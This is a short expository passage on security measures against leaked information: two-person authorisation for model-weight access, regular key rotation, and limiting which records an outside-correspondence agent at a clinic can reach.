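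Similarly, Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to model weights, so one leaked password should not be enough to get at them. Replacing keys regularly also limits what a receiver can do, because a leaked key stops working once it is replaced.

These measures only work on receivers and systems that the operator controls. An employer or blackmailer who learns a patient's diagnosis can use it without anyone's approval, and the patient can't replace the diagnosis as one would a leaked key. To protect such facts, the operator has to restrict what information the sender can access, for example by giving the clinic's outside correspondence to an agent that has no access to medical records.
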